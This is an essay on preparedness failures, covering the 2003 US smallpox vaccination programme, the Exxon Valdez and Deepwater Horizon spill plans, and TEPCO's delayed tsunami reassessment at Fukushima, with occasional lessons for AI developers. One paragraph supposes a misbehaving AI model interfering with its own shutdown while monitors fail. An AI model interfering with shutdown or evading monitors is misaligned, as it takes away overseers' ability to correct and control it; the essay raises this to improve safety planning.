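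Health workers had to weigh these risks against a threat they were told little about. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* describes the evidence that officials shared as incomplete and vague. One clinician said it was not enough for a president to say "I'm worried about this; trust me". The head of a large hospital system suspected that the government was withholding knowledge of something worse, such as a weaponised virus. The CDC could not resolve these doubts, perhaps because it had not seen the intelligence itself.

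The hurry made people more suspicious, because they could not see why everything had to happen in 30 days if no attack was imminent. The CDC issued the final consent materials the day before vaccination started, and because the schedule left no time, it declined to test whether volunteers could understand the screening forms. Many health workers connected the rush with the coming war in Iraq, a link that officials sometimes hinted at and sometimes denied.

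Officials responded with more pressure than evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Few Volunteer for Smallpox Vaccination* reported that they appealed to health workers' patriotism and used stronger language about the threat. In March, the surgeon general and the CDC's director got vaccinated in public. Some newspaper editorials called those who declined "refuseniks". Hundreds of hospitals still did not take part, though many said they would reconsider if the risk rose or a case appeared.

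### The pace before and after the invasion

The invasion of Iraq began on March 19, 2003. The weekly averages below come from running totals published by GAO, the Institute of Medicine and the CDC. The CDC's *Notice to Readers* (2003) gives a total from just before the invasion.

| Period | Civilians vaccinated by the end | Average per week | Source of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 24 to February 21, 2003 | 7,354 | 1,840 | GAO |
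| February 21 to March 14 | 21,698 | 4,780 | CDC |
| March 14 to April 4 | 31,297 | 3,200 | GAO |
| April 4 to April 25 | 34,541 | 1,080 | CDC |
| April 25 to July 25 | 38,004 | 270 | Institute of Medicine |
| July 25, 2003 to July 31, 2004 | 39,579 | 30 | Institute of Medicine |

The collapse in April had at least two causes, and we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed. In late March health workers learned that two civilian women and a man in the military programme had died of heart attacks within about three weeks of vaccination. Later research found no more heart attacks than would be expected among similar people. But doctors were also seeing inflammation in and around the heart, which was not among the vaccine's listed side effects, and evidence from the military programme suggested that the vaccine was causing it. The CDC began excluding people with heart disease or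 several risk factors for it, and several states suspended vaccination.

Over the same weeks, the war went quickly and no smallpox appeared. Raymond Strikas, the CDC's director of smallpox preparedness, blamed both the quick victory and the heart cases for the near halt in vaccinations, according to California Healthline's *Federal Smallpox Vaccination Programs at Near ‘Halt’*. Officials neither repeated nor revised their assessment of the threat, so volunteers judged it for themselves. The compensation law did not bring them back, although it might have done more in January, before the heart cases were known.

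The 30-day plan had already failed because of refusals and slow preparation by the weeks just before the invasion, when vaccination was at its fastest. Even at that pace, the programme would have needed two years to reach 500,000 people, so neither the war nor the heart cases explains why it missed its target.

### The soldiers who could not refuse

The Defense Department started vaccinating in December 2002, and vaccination was compulsory for the personnel it selected unless they had a medical exemption. It had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by early May 2003 and 501,946 by October, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a separate report on the military programme. It vaccinated 64,000 people in its busiest week, more than the civilian programme vaccinated in a year and a half.

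The military and civilian programmes used vaccine from the same national stockpile and largely the same medical guidelines. Soldiers heard the same public statements about the threat and the same news about heart attacks as civilians did, and the military had found 58 cases of heart inflammation by October. So neither a vaccine shortage nor alarm over side effects was enough by itself to stop a mass vaccination. The obvious remaining difference between the programmes is that civilians could refuse the vaccine.

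Soldiers were also younger and healthier than hospital staff, and many were about to deploy to the region where officials most feared an attack, so they had more to gain from vaccination. Those living in deployed units did not live with small children or sick relatives whom they could infect. Medical exemption rates in those units were 4.9% to 7.8%, compared with 11% to 34% across units generally.

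The military had also prepared better. It had learned from four years of trouble with its anthrax vaccine that troops resented being poorly informed about the threat and the side effects. For smallpox, it ran a pilot with about 2,000 vaccinations of health workers, none of whom passed the virus to a patient. It trained some 500 medical staff from all the services, had commanders explain the programme with medical personnel there to answer questions, and used focus groups to improve its leaflets. Because the military combined careful explanation with compulsion, it is impossible to tell from the totals how many soldiers would have volunteered. The military would have had to offer some units a choice to find out.

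### Numbers in place of readiness

When the civilian programme fell behind, the CDC began to say that the number of people vaccinated did not matter much. Its director suggested that as few as 50,000 would be enough but did not explain how the agency had arrived at that figure, which the programme never reached. In November 2003 she said that the CDC had never had a vaccination programme, only a preparedness programme, although its official name was the National Smallpox Vaccination Program.

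The Institute of Medicine concluded that because nobody had defined preparedness at the start, the number of people vaccinated "became a proxy" for it. This total was easy to publish every week, but it did not show how vaccinations were distributed. Half of the people vaccinated by early April were in eight states, and in June only 40% of acute-care hospitals had at least one vaccinated employee. Even with 50,000 people vaccinated nationwide, much of the country could have lacked a working team.

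Readiness would have meant recognising a first case quickly, reporting it, isolating the patient, tracing contacts and vaccinating large numbers of people in time. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2003) called for response teams with assigned jobs, regular training, reliable communication and tested plans. The government's one measurable goal was for every state to be able to vaccinate its whole population within ten days. Most states believed they could, but no data confirmed it. It was also unclear why ten days was the right target, since the vaccine works best within three or four days of exposure.

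The CDC tried to write better measures, and by November 2003 it had a draft list of 127 indicators, ten of them specific to smallpox. It kept revising the list, and none of the indicators was in use when the institute finished its last report. The institute had also called for a pause after the first phase to plan and check safety, but the CDC wanted to keep up momentum. The institute could publish criticism but had no power to make the CDC act on it.

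Trying to reach the vaccination target also took staff and money from other public health work. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies said smallpox work was harming their other bioterrorism planning, and 53% had diverted resources from services such as childhood immunisation.

Virginia Commonwealth University's health system vaccinated nobody in advance, but it adapted its buildings for smallpox patients, trained staff to diagnose and treat the disease, and planned how to vaccinate them quickly after an attack. It also listed what would make it reconsider: a case anywhere in the world, a government warning of serious risk, or the discovery of virus outside the two official laboratories. The Institute of Medicine cited this as a good example of preparedness, although the system added nobody to the official count of people vaccinated.

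### Were the refusers right?

No attack came, but that alone does not show that those who refused the vaccine were right, just as an uneventful January 2000 did not show that Y2K repairs were unnecessary. Better evidence came in 2004, when a Senate committee judged the evidence that Iraq had smallpox to be weak and the CIA's special adviser found no direct evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired the virus. These findings support those who doubted the threat from Iraq, but they do not show whether the other suspected countries had the virus.

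Whether a health worker had good reason to accept the vaccine depended heavily on the chance of an attack. As a rough calculation, if the vaccine kills one or two people in a million and smallpox kills 30% of those infected, a worker who cares only about surviving should be vaccinated in advance if the chance of catching smallpox is above roughly 3 to 7 in a million. A nurse who put the chance of an attack at 1%, and her chance of being infected in one at 1 in 1,000, would face a risk of 10 in a million and should accept. If she put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, the risk would be 1 in a million and refusing would be safer. The calculation assumes that the worker has never been vaccinated before and that the vaccine protects completely. It leaves out the danger to patients, the public benefit of having teams ready, and the option of vaccinating soon after exposure. That last option strengthens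 the case for waiting.

Reasonable people could therefore decide either way, and officials would not or could not give them the number they most needed. Modlin said that even the government's advisers "can't put a number on that". Those who refused did overestimate one danger, since the heart attacks turned out to be no more common than expected. Studies published in 2005 found fewer bad reactions overall than many experts had feared, according to California Healthline's *Studies Examine Adverse Events in Government Smallpox Vaccine Program*, although careful screening probably helped. But heart inflammation was a real problem, with 21 suspected or probable civilian cases by the end of 2003.

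Most people who refused the vaccine seem to have judged sensibly given what they knew. The strongest argument for refusing was that existing methods would be enough. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox and took the vaccine publicly in March 2003, said in July 2004 that first responders no longer needed it. By then the country had enough vaccine for everyone, and many cities had become better at responding.

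### What an order can achieve

Compulsion worked for the military because anyone can count and check vaccinations, and the vaccine works equally well on soldiers who think the programme is pointless. A red, itchy bump within two to four days shows that the vaccine has taken. About 95% of people in the pilot developed one, and the rest had to be vaccinated again.

In May and June 2003, pet prairie dogs infected people in several Midwestern states with monkeypox, a disease that is related to smallpox and resembles it. The smallpox programme had helped, because clinicians knew more about such rashes, and vaccine and trained vaccinators were already nearby. But 13 days passed before anyone alerted the CDC, apparently because local experts were trying to identify the disease themselves. A similar delay with smallpox could have led to many deaths. Even when a rule requires doctors to report suspicious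 rashes, they still have to judge which rashes are suspicious.

AI companies face the same limit with engineers who run a required test, see that it passes and move on. To get them to look more closely, leaders have to give them some reason to believe in the danger, and the smallpox programme suggests that withholding the evidence makes that much harder.

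## Oil spill response plans in Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico

Unlike the smallpox response teams of 2003, Alaska's plan for a large oil spill was used in a real emergency. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of seven oil companies that included Exxon and BP, had been writing and revising the plan for twelve years. Its response barge was supposed to reach a spill within five hours but took more than fourteen. Alaska then rebuilt the system with much stricter requirements. When a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP had an approved response plan with many of the original Alaska plan's faults.

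### A plan approved nine days before the oil

The Alaska pipeline carries oil 800 miles to a terminal at Valdez, where tankers load it and sail out through the sound. Alyeska had promised to complete and test its spill plan a year before the pipeline opened, but it sent reviewers an unfinished draft with less than a year to go. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), a panel the governor appointed after the spill, reconstructed what happened next from letters and memos.

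Randy Bayliss, who reviewed Alyeska's draft spill plan for the state's environment department, wrote that anyone who had to read it should get the hours back as sick leave. He noticed that Alyeska had assigned the same 11,000 feet of boom, the floating barrier that contains oil, to three places at once. The state wanted several times as much boom, with some of it stored around the sound, and Alyeska refused. The Coast Guard's regional commander thought the plan "quite good" but wanted equipment closer to the open sea. Federal officials approved the plan on June 11, 1977, and oil began to flow nine days later. That December, Bayliss checked the terminal's equipment against its list and found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing.

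In 1976 Alaska passed a law that gave the state wide powers over tankers and paid for some of its inspectors through a charge on the tankers. Chevron and seven other companies sued, and the state lost both the powers and the money when a federal court struck down much of the law.

### How the response crew disappeared

At first, a contractor's crew at the terminal worked only on spill response. Alyeska replaced it with a dedicated crew of its own employees and then, in the early 1980s, gave the job to people who also loaded tankers and ran the water treatment plant. George Nelson, Alyeska's president, later called this "far and away the best way to have it staffed".

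Jim Woodle disagreed. He had commanded the Coast Guard's safety office in Valdez before becoming the terminal's marine superintendent in 1982, and he told the commission that the average shift fell from 18 people to between eight and ten in two years. The number of recorded spills also fell, which managers took as a sign that they needed less capacity to respond. Woodle attributed the drop to the staff cuts. A dedicated crew had previously investigated every patch of oil. After the cuts, a supervisor had to stop loading a tanker to investigate one and was reluctant to do so, and spills that nobody investigated went unrecorded.

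In April 1984 Woodle gave Nelson a letter expressing "serious doubt" that Alyeska could clean up even a medium-sized spill. Alyeska fired Woodle within hours.

Dan Lawn, who ran the Valdez office of the state's environment department, wrote in 1982 that the plan probably met the regulations on paper, but that the rates at which Alyeska said it could recover oil were 80% too high. The department approved the plan six months later, explaining in its letter that a scenario supplied by Alyeska "demonstrates on paper" that the company could clean up a major spill. Lawn's office never had enough staff to inspect the terminal properly, and he thought Alyeska took this to mean that the state had lost interest. In 1986 Alyeska asked inspectors to give a day's notice of visits, and in 1988 it told them not to bring cameras without permission.

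Drills exposed the decline in readiness, but little changed. In 1980 a deep-sea boom failed to inflate, as had happened in two earlier drills, yet the state's observer praised a "very professionally executed" exercise. In a later drill, a boat got trapped inside the boom, a truck's battery went flat, and an Alyeska employee left a hose partly rolled up to avoid having to roll it all up again. A 1986 drill went better, after the company had spent at least a week preparing its equipment. Tom McCarty, a state official who watched it, wanted the next drill to start unannounced at 10 p.m. on January 2.

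The state did insist on an unannounced drill that November, using floating oranges in place of oil. Alyeska said beforehand that it would not interrupt tanker traffic, and an official judged the result acceptable, "but not by a wide margin". The plan won conditional approval in 1987. Drills could reveal failures, but the state never suspended that approval because its only strong penalty was to stop the oil, which supplied most of its income. Bill Ross, who had headed the environment department, told the commission that an enforcement policy whose only option is "the nuclear one" is not very good.

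### What Alyeska promised and what happened

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied Alyeska's 1987 plan in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), after ten days of interviews in Alaska. About two-thirds of the plan's 248 pages were maps and equipment lists. State regulators had made Alyeska include a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, or 8.4 million gallons. Alyeska gave the scenario two pages and began by calling such a spill "highly unlikely".

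In the scenario, the sea is calm, visibility is good, communications never fail and every agency knows its job. The wind is lighter than in the plan's other scenario, which covers a spill one-fiftieth the size. Responders recover half the oil at sea, and only 5% stays in the environment.

Alyeska told the state that a spill of this size could be expected once every 241 years. That rate implies a chance of about 12% over the 30 years the terminal was expected to operate, and an average of 830 barrels of spilled oil a year. Spills of 1,000 barrels, the size Alyeska considered most likely, would have to happen about every 14 months to release as much oil, so even by the company's own figures, the rare large spill deserved most of the attention.

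The table compares the planned response with the actual one. The National Response Team's *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a report to the president by 14 federal agencies, gives the five-hour target, and IncidentNews' *T/V Exxon Valdez* (1989), a federal log, gives the time it took to surround the ship.

| Step | 1987 plan | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Barge with boom and skimmers reaches the ship | Within 5 hours | 14 hours 24 minutes after the first report |
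| Boom surrounds the ship | Within about 5 hours | Within 35 hours |
| Oil recovered at sea | 50%, with no firm date | About 1% in the first three days |

A winter storm had damaged the barge, and its gear was ashore, some of it under several feet of snow. Only one Alyeska worker there could operate both the forklift that moved the equipment and the crane that lifted it aboard, so he alternated between them. Alyeska asked to spray 50,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil slicks, but it had fewer than 4,000 gallons at the terminal and no aircraft to spray them. Some of the delay was not Alyeska's fault. An Exxon official on the ship twice turned down offers to surround the ship with boom, and a Coast Guard message about pumping out the remaining oil led Alyeska to move its cranes to another job.

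The barge might not have helped much even if it had arrived on time. Clarke doubted that any amount of boom could have held so much oil, and GAO's *Coast Guard* (1989) also found that the available technology was inadequate for a spill of this size. The commission, however, thought that a good plan, properly carried out, might have kept the oil off the shore. The weather stayed calm for almost three days before a storm spread the slick, so a prompt response would at least have had time to work. But if equipment could not clean up such a spill, the plan's claim that half of it could be recovered was false whether or not the barge was ready.

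Fishermen from Cordova, a town that depended on salmon, did some of the first effective work. They had the most to lose but no place in the official response, and they had been offering their boats since the first morning. Exxon and the state didn't agree to use them until four days after the grounding. The fishermen then protected three hatcheries with layers of boom.

### Why organizations write plans that cannot work

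Clarke calls paper plans of this kind "fantasy documents". Clarke's later book, *Mission Improbable*, includes Alyeska's among its examples of plans for oil spills, reactor meltdowns and nuclear war. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war listed who would replace officials who died, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

According to Clarke, organizations write such plans because other people need reassurance before they will allow a dangerous activity. An oil company cannot get a pipeline approved by admitting that nobody knows how to clean up after a wrecked supertanker. So planners treat the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of one they can handle, which makes an uncertainty that nobody can measure seem like a manageable risk. Electricity companies, for example, know how to deal with storms, so they based their plans for reactor accidents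 on their storm plans.

Clarke accepts that greed was part of the reason Alyeska's plan was so thin, but greed can't explain why regulators, who made no profit from the plan, approved it. He found that officials everywhere had come to share a habit of mind he calls the disqualification heuristic. They gave great weight to reassuring evidence, such as twelve years without a major spill, and filtered out whatever contradicted it. When the Coast Guard admiral who later oversaw the cleanup heard of the wreck, he said, "That's impossible. We have the perfect system."

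The commission's records suggest that Clarke gives too little weight to power. Lawn, Bayliss, McCarty and Woodle all saw the danger and put it in writing years before the wreck. Their superiors had warnings but lacked staff, legal authority and a penalty they were willing to use, so approving a doubtful plan was the easiest way to finish the review. An organization could train every official to think clearly about rare disasters and still approve the same plan.

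In a review of Clarke's book, Mauro Guillén (2001) complained that Clarke never settles whether paper plans do harm or simply do nothing. He suspected that they do harm, because people who believe a plan exists become less careful about prevention. The National Response Team had likewise suggested that the plans in Alaska arguably reinforced "a dangerous complacency". Neither could show this directly, because the years without a spill would have made people complacent even without the plans.

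Planning theorists raise a different objection, which is that a plan can be useful even if nobody carries it out. *Against implementation* describes city plans that were never carried out but whose ideas later planners revived and partly built. Alaska offers some support for this. In 1977 a Coast Guard officer proposed stationing two equipped barges in the sound, one of them near the reef that the Exxon Valdez later hit. The plans of the 1980s left out the idea, but after the wreck Alyeska did station equipment around the sound. The 200,000-barrel scenario was also useful, in a way its writers cannot have intended, because it included times and quantities that anyone could compare with what happened.

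Nelson defended the plan by saying it dealt well with the most likely spill, of one or two thousand barrels. Preparing first for common accidents is reasonable, and the state's rules required little more. GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response Related to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) confirms that Alyeska had bought equipment and trained people only for that likely accident. But the company could have admitted this in the plan. Clarke argues that organizations should openly admit what they cannot control. An honest version of the large-spill scenario would have included a gale on a winter night with the barge under repair, and an estimate of how much oil would reach the beaches. If the company had told the people who lived there, they could have decided whether to demand more tugs, slower ships or no tankers at all.

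Planners for advanced AI face the same temptation. A company can write that it will shut down a misbehaving model and investigate, and the scenario will look convincing if it assumes that the monitors work, the right engineer is awake and the model does not interfere. A reviewer can learn more by changing those assumptions one at a time and asking what would happen next.

### What Alaska changed

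After the spill, the state threatened to close the terminal, a step it had avoided threatening for twelve years, unless Alyeska created a system within 38 days that could handle a spill of 10 million gallons. The order required at least 12 responders on duty day and night, two escort vessels for every loaded tanker and a start on containment within two hours. Alyeska met the deadline with an interim plan, which showed that much of what it had resisted since 1976 had been possible.

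Congress made many of these changes harder to reverse with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act required operators of tankers and offshore wells to plan for a worst-case spill, and the federal government to hold unannounced drills. It also began phasing out single-hulled tankers and required two escorts for those in the sound, a rule that Congress later extended to double-hulled tankers. Alyeska set up a permanent force of tugs, barges and trained crews. It also pays local fishing crews, who had to beg for a role in 1989, to train each year.

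The most unusual addition was a citizens' council, with members from the towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native communities that the oil had reached or threatened. Alyeska pays for the council under a contract that lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, but does not choose its members or control its findings. The council hires its own experts, watches drills and publishes what it thinks of the plans. It can't order anyone to act, but it fixes a weakness of the 1980s, when Lawn's warnings stayed in office files and the public found out too late. An AI developer could similarly pay for outside reviewers under a contract that the company could not cancel after a bad report.

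The escort tugs have an advantage over most preparedness work because they are useful on every voyage. A tug can prevent a spill by holding a drifting tanker off the rocks, and anyone on shore can see whether it is there. A barge full of containment boom may sit unused for decades, and somebody has to keep checking that the equipment still works.

In the three decades after 1989, no tanker spill in the sound came close to the size of the Exxon Valdez spill. That is consistent with better prevention, but a spill expected once in 241 years would probably not have recurred by then anyway. There have also been lapses, as in December 2009, when a tug from the escort fleet was out looking for ice, ran onto the reef that the Exxon Valdez had hit, and leaked diesel fuel.

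Falling income is the longer-term threat. By 2023 the pipeline carried about a quarter as much oil as at its peak in 1988, so its owners had less income to pay for safety. That year the council published a review it had commissioned after terminal workers raised concerns. The reviewer linked budget and staff cuts to weaker safety management at the terminal and called for independent audits. The review dealt more with the terminal than with the tugs and response crews, so it does not show that the response to a spill had decayed. But the same pressures had preceded the decline of the 1980s, and this time the warning was public. The state has a similar problem because its spill office depends partly on a charge on each barrel, so the office's income falls with production even though a full tanker is as dangerous as before.

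### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, a BP well a mile under the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. BP's response plan was nearly 600 pages long. The marine scientist Rick Steiner, who had followed the Exxon Valdez spill, complained in Grist's *The 7 dumbest things in BP's spill response plan* (2010) that the plan was mostly lists, phone numbers and blank forms. He said it never discussed how to stop a deep-water blowout.

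BP's Gulf plan also listed the walrus among the animals to protect, although walruses live in the Arctic. One of the wildlife experts it listed, Peter Lutz, had died in 2005. Other oil companies' plans contained the same mistakes. According to SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*, one small Texas contractor had written the Gulf plans of five big oil companies. Four of the plans mentioned walruses, and three gave Lutz's phone number.

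BP's promise about capacity mattered more than the walruses, which were embarrassing but harmless. BP had told regulators that it could skim and remove about 490,000 barrels of oil a day, roughly eight times what the well released at its worst. By early July, skimmers were averaging fewer than 900 barrels a day. The well flowed for 87 days before BP capped it. The blog post *Opportunity knocks* (2010) quotes a BP spokesman as saying that the company had mounted the largest spill response in history and that "many, many elements of it have worked well". BP did assemble a huge fleet, but its skimmers collected oil at less than 1/500 of the rate it had promised regulators.

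BP must have known what had changed in Alaska, since it part-owned Alyeska. Federal law had changed too, and the Gulf plans existed partly because the Oil Pollution Act required companies to plan for the worst case. That requirement applied everywhere, but most of what made Alaska's new plan credible was local. The Gulf had no equivalent of Alaska's citizens' council, which had funding and a contract. Members of such a council might have read the Gulf plan and noticed that it mentioned walruses, which don't live there. Alaska's escort tugs would have been no help with a well. The state order that forced Alyeska to act had come from officials whose own coast was covered in oil, while the federal agency that approved the Gulf plans also collected the government's drilling revenue.

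The shared contractor made the problem worse. When every company submits much the same document, a reviewer who has approved one has little reason to question the next, and comes to treat standard industry practice as evidence that a plan is adequate. *Contingency Planning*, an early review of the disaster, described regulators who had repeatedly approved such plans as "not just asleep but comatose". It also acknowledged that nobody then had the technology to contain an uncontrolled flow of oil a mile underwater, so stricter reviewers might have had to refuse permission to drill.

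According to the same review, the rig's crew held regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives on the night of the explosion. But neither BP nor the government appears ever to have held a full-scale test of its plan for the worst spill.

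## Tsunami reassessment at Japanese nuclear plants, 2006 to 2011

Alyeska and BP had approved plans on paper, but the work required at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, never got as far as a plan. In 2006 the regulator told nuclear operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. By spring 2008, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a calculation showing that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site. TEPCO was still studying the question on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

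### Two heights that mattered

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep cooling it, and most of them need electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi, the seawater pumps stood near the shore, about 4 metres above the local reference sea level. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. Their emergency generators, switchboards and batteries were on the ground floor or in basements.

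*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes two "cliff edges" at Fukushima Daiichi. A wave one metre above the design height of about 6 metres would knock out the seawater pumps. A wave one metre above the 10-metre site would also cut off all power, and staff would lose control of the reactors. Some TEPCO engineers took this for granted before the accident. In 2011 the water reached 14 to 15 metres and stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the main buildings, according to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*.

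### A deadline that TEPCO moved

In September 2006, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) ordered operators to show that existing plants could withstand even a very improbable tsunami, if it could reasonably be expected during the plant's life. NAIIC, the commission of inquiry that Japan's parliament set up after the accident, found that the official deadline was June 2009. TEPCO moved it on its own to January 2016, more than nine years after the order.

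TEPCO's early delay was excusable because an earthquake in July 2007 damaged its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and interrupted the rechecks. TEPCO filed an interim report on Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2008 and reports on the other five units in June 2009, but left tsunami safety for later. NISA accepted the Unit 5 report even though, besides the reactor building, it covered only seven of many important pieces of safety equipment.

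NISA did nothing to enforce the June 2009 deadline. It had told operators to make improvements on their own initiative. NAIIC found that by March 2011 TEPCO had completed none of the required earthquake reinforcements on Units 1 to 3. NISA had interim reports to review while the harder work remained unfinished.

### From 3 metres to 15.7

TEPCO had raised its wave estimate before. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) traces the original figure to the Chilean tsunami of 1960, the highest on record at a nearby port. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method that nearly doubled the estimate, and TEPCO raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. The method assumed no large earthquake directly off Fukushima, because there was no record of one.

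Five months later, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima. In late 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers decided that the recheck had to take this assessment into account. A TEPCO subsidiary then applied a model of the earthquake that caused a destructive tsunami in 1896 to the area off Fukushima and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International lists a further revision of the official figure in 2009.

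| Year | Wave height at Fukushima Daiichi | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Highest wave on record | TEPCO |
| 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 m | Engineers' society method | TEPCO |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Government earthquake assessment | TEPCO |
| 2009 | 5.4 to 6.1 m | Engineers' society method with newer sea-floor data | Nuclear Engineering International |
| 2011 | 14 to 15 m | Marks left by the flood | TEPCO |

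A year after the 15.7-metre result, then, TEPCO raised the top of its official range by 40 centimetres.

These heights don't show how likely each wave was. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers estimated that a wave would exceed 10 metres once in tens of thousands of years. Okuyama writes that by the end of 2010 they may have known of an estimate of slightly less than once in 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of such a wave during 40 years of operation is about 0.4%, so an executive who expected never to see one would probably have been right.

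The regulator's rough target, however, was for a reactor's containment to fail no more than about once in 100,000 years. A wave above 10 metres was almost certain to cause such a failure, so tsunamis alone could raise the plant's failure rate to nearly ten times the target. The failure rates TEPCO had published for Units 1 to 4 were far lower, at 1.0 to 1.5 in 100 million years, because they left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

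### The meeting of July 31, 2008

The civil engineers began to study breakwaters and a seawall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen. On July 31, 2008, they met Sakae Muto, then second in command of the nuclear division. Muto decided to ask the engineers' society to study the government's assessment. He would keep the existing design height until the results came in.

Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified, "I lost heart". His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected that further research would still point to a large wave. Toshiaki Sakai, who headed their group, saw the decision as "buying time". They gave this testimony about a decade later, when they had reason to distance themselves from the decision. But it fits their actions at the time, because they kept pressing for countermeasures the year after the decision.

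Their own department heads were doubtful. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's deputy head, told prosecutors he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the 15.7-metre figure and thought it unrealistic to defend against such a wave. He admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for this. Masao Yoshida, the department's head, thought academics could call anything possible, but that this was not enough to design a plant around. Yoshida, who was in charge of the plant when the wave arrived, later called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject.

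TEPCO's organization made these doubts hard to overcome. The civil engineers understood waves but knew little about what flooding would do to a reactor, while the reactor engineers understood the effects of flooding but knew little about waves. The civil engineers appear to have had only two chances to discuss tsunamis with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to senior people in the smoking room.

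In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on countermeasures. A manager responsible for equipment asked Sakai whether he could expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with no agreed water level. Sakai conceded the point. Because Muto had requested a study, only the engineers' society could now settle the water level, and this gave other departments a reason to wait as well. TEPCO did not form a working group on tsunami measures until August 2010.

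On March 3, 2011, TEPCO and other power companies asked officials to change the wording of a draft government report on past tsunamis. On March 7, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO gave NISA a briefing paper on studies in which a wave could reach about 10 metres. It had waited nearly three years after its own calculation to do so.

### Honest doubt and delay

The science was uncertain enough that an executive could reasonably want specialists to settle the matter. The engineers' society and the government's earthquake panel disagreed about whether a large earthquake could originate off the coast of Fukushima. TEPCO stressed that the 2008 calculation was a trial based on hypothetical assumptions, and that wave estimates by two prefectures had not exceeded its own. In 2009 and 2010 it also searched for sediment from the Jogan tsunami of 869, and found none in southern Fukushima prefecture.

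TEPCO's handling of the request is harder to defend. It did not commission the study until June 2009, more than ten months after Muto's decision and in the month the full recheck was due. It took no precautions in the meantime. NAIIC found that TEPCO used probability calculations to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, but called the same kind of calculation too uncertain to justify countermeasures.

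Some decisions did not depend on the study. The exact wave height matters a great deal for a seawall, which fails if it is too low, but watertight doors and spare batteries would have been useful whether the water reached 11 metres or 15. A paper for a February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had already listed waterproofing buildings and sealing doors among the measures to examine. Okuyama estimated that such work would have cost tens of millions to billions of yen.

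A request for more research is easier to trust if the organization takes cheap precautions while it waits and says in advance which results would make it do more. Virginia Commonwealth University's health system set such conditions for smallpox vaccination. TEPCO responded to uncertainty about tsunami risk by changing nothing, unlike OpenAI, which slowed down because it was uncertain about Astra.

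### What the courts decided

Japanese prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, so court-appointed lawyers brought the case. They charged Muto, Katsumata and the former vice president Ichiro Takekuro with negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly hospital evacuees, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The executives said they knew about the tsunami studies but did not manage daily operations and had trusted the people in charge of safety. DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* quotes Takekuro as saying, "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure". Trust in staff is an awkward defence for Muto, because TEPCO's tsunami specialists wanted countermeasures, although their department heads did not.

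The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. Newsday reported that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025 (Katsumata had died), ruling that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The Japan Times (2025) noted that the case ended with nobody held criminally responsible for the accident.

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion in a civil suit brought by shareholders. The court considered the government's 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and held that managers had been obliged to act on it. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment did not give the company enough reason to start building defences quickly.

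It is odd to call the flood "unforeseeable" when it was slightly lower than TEPCO had calculated. But the 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake from the assessment, which TEPCO had used in its calculation. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court found that a seawall designed for the predicted wave would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami.

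That finding leaves open whether cheaper measures would have worked. In 2017 the Maebashi District Court concluded that TEPCO could have avoided the accident by raising the generators' air intakes, or by putting backup generators and switchboards on higher ground. A cheap precaution can be worth taking on much weaker evidence than a court needs to hold someone liable.

### When preparing looks like a confession

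According to TEPCO's 2013 report, another reason for the delay was that the company's design staff assumed "just acknowledging the necessity of a tsunami countermeasure" would mean that the existing plant was unsafe. They expected local communities and regulators to then demand excessive measures, and perhaps a long shutdown. In October 2012, the company had admitted a similar fear that new precautions might add "momentum to anti-nuclear movements" (Common Dreams, 2012).

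This fear also affected which measures TEPCO considered. Its staff thought only complete protection would satisfy the public, so they focused on keeping the water out. That required a huge seawall, which was hard to justify without certainty about the wave. Partial measures such as watertight rooms and portable power were affordable, but adopting them meant admitting that water might get in.

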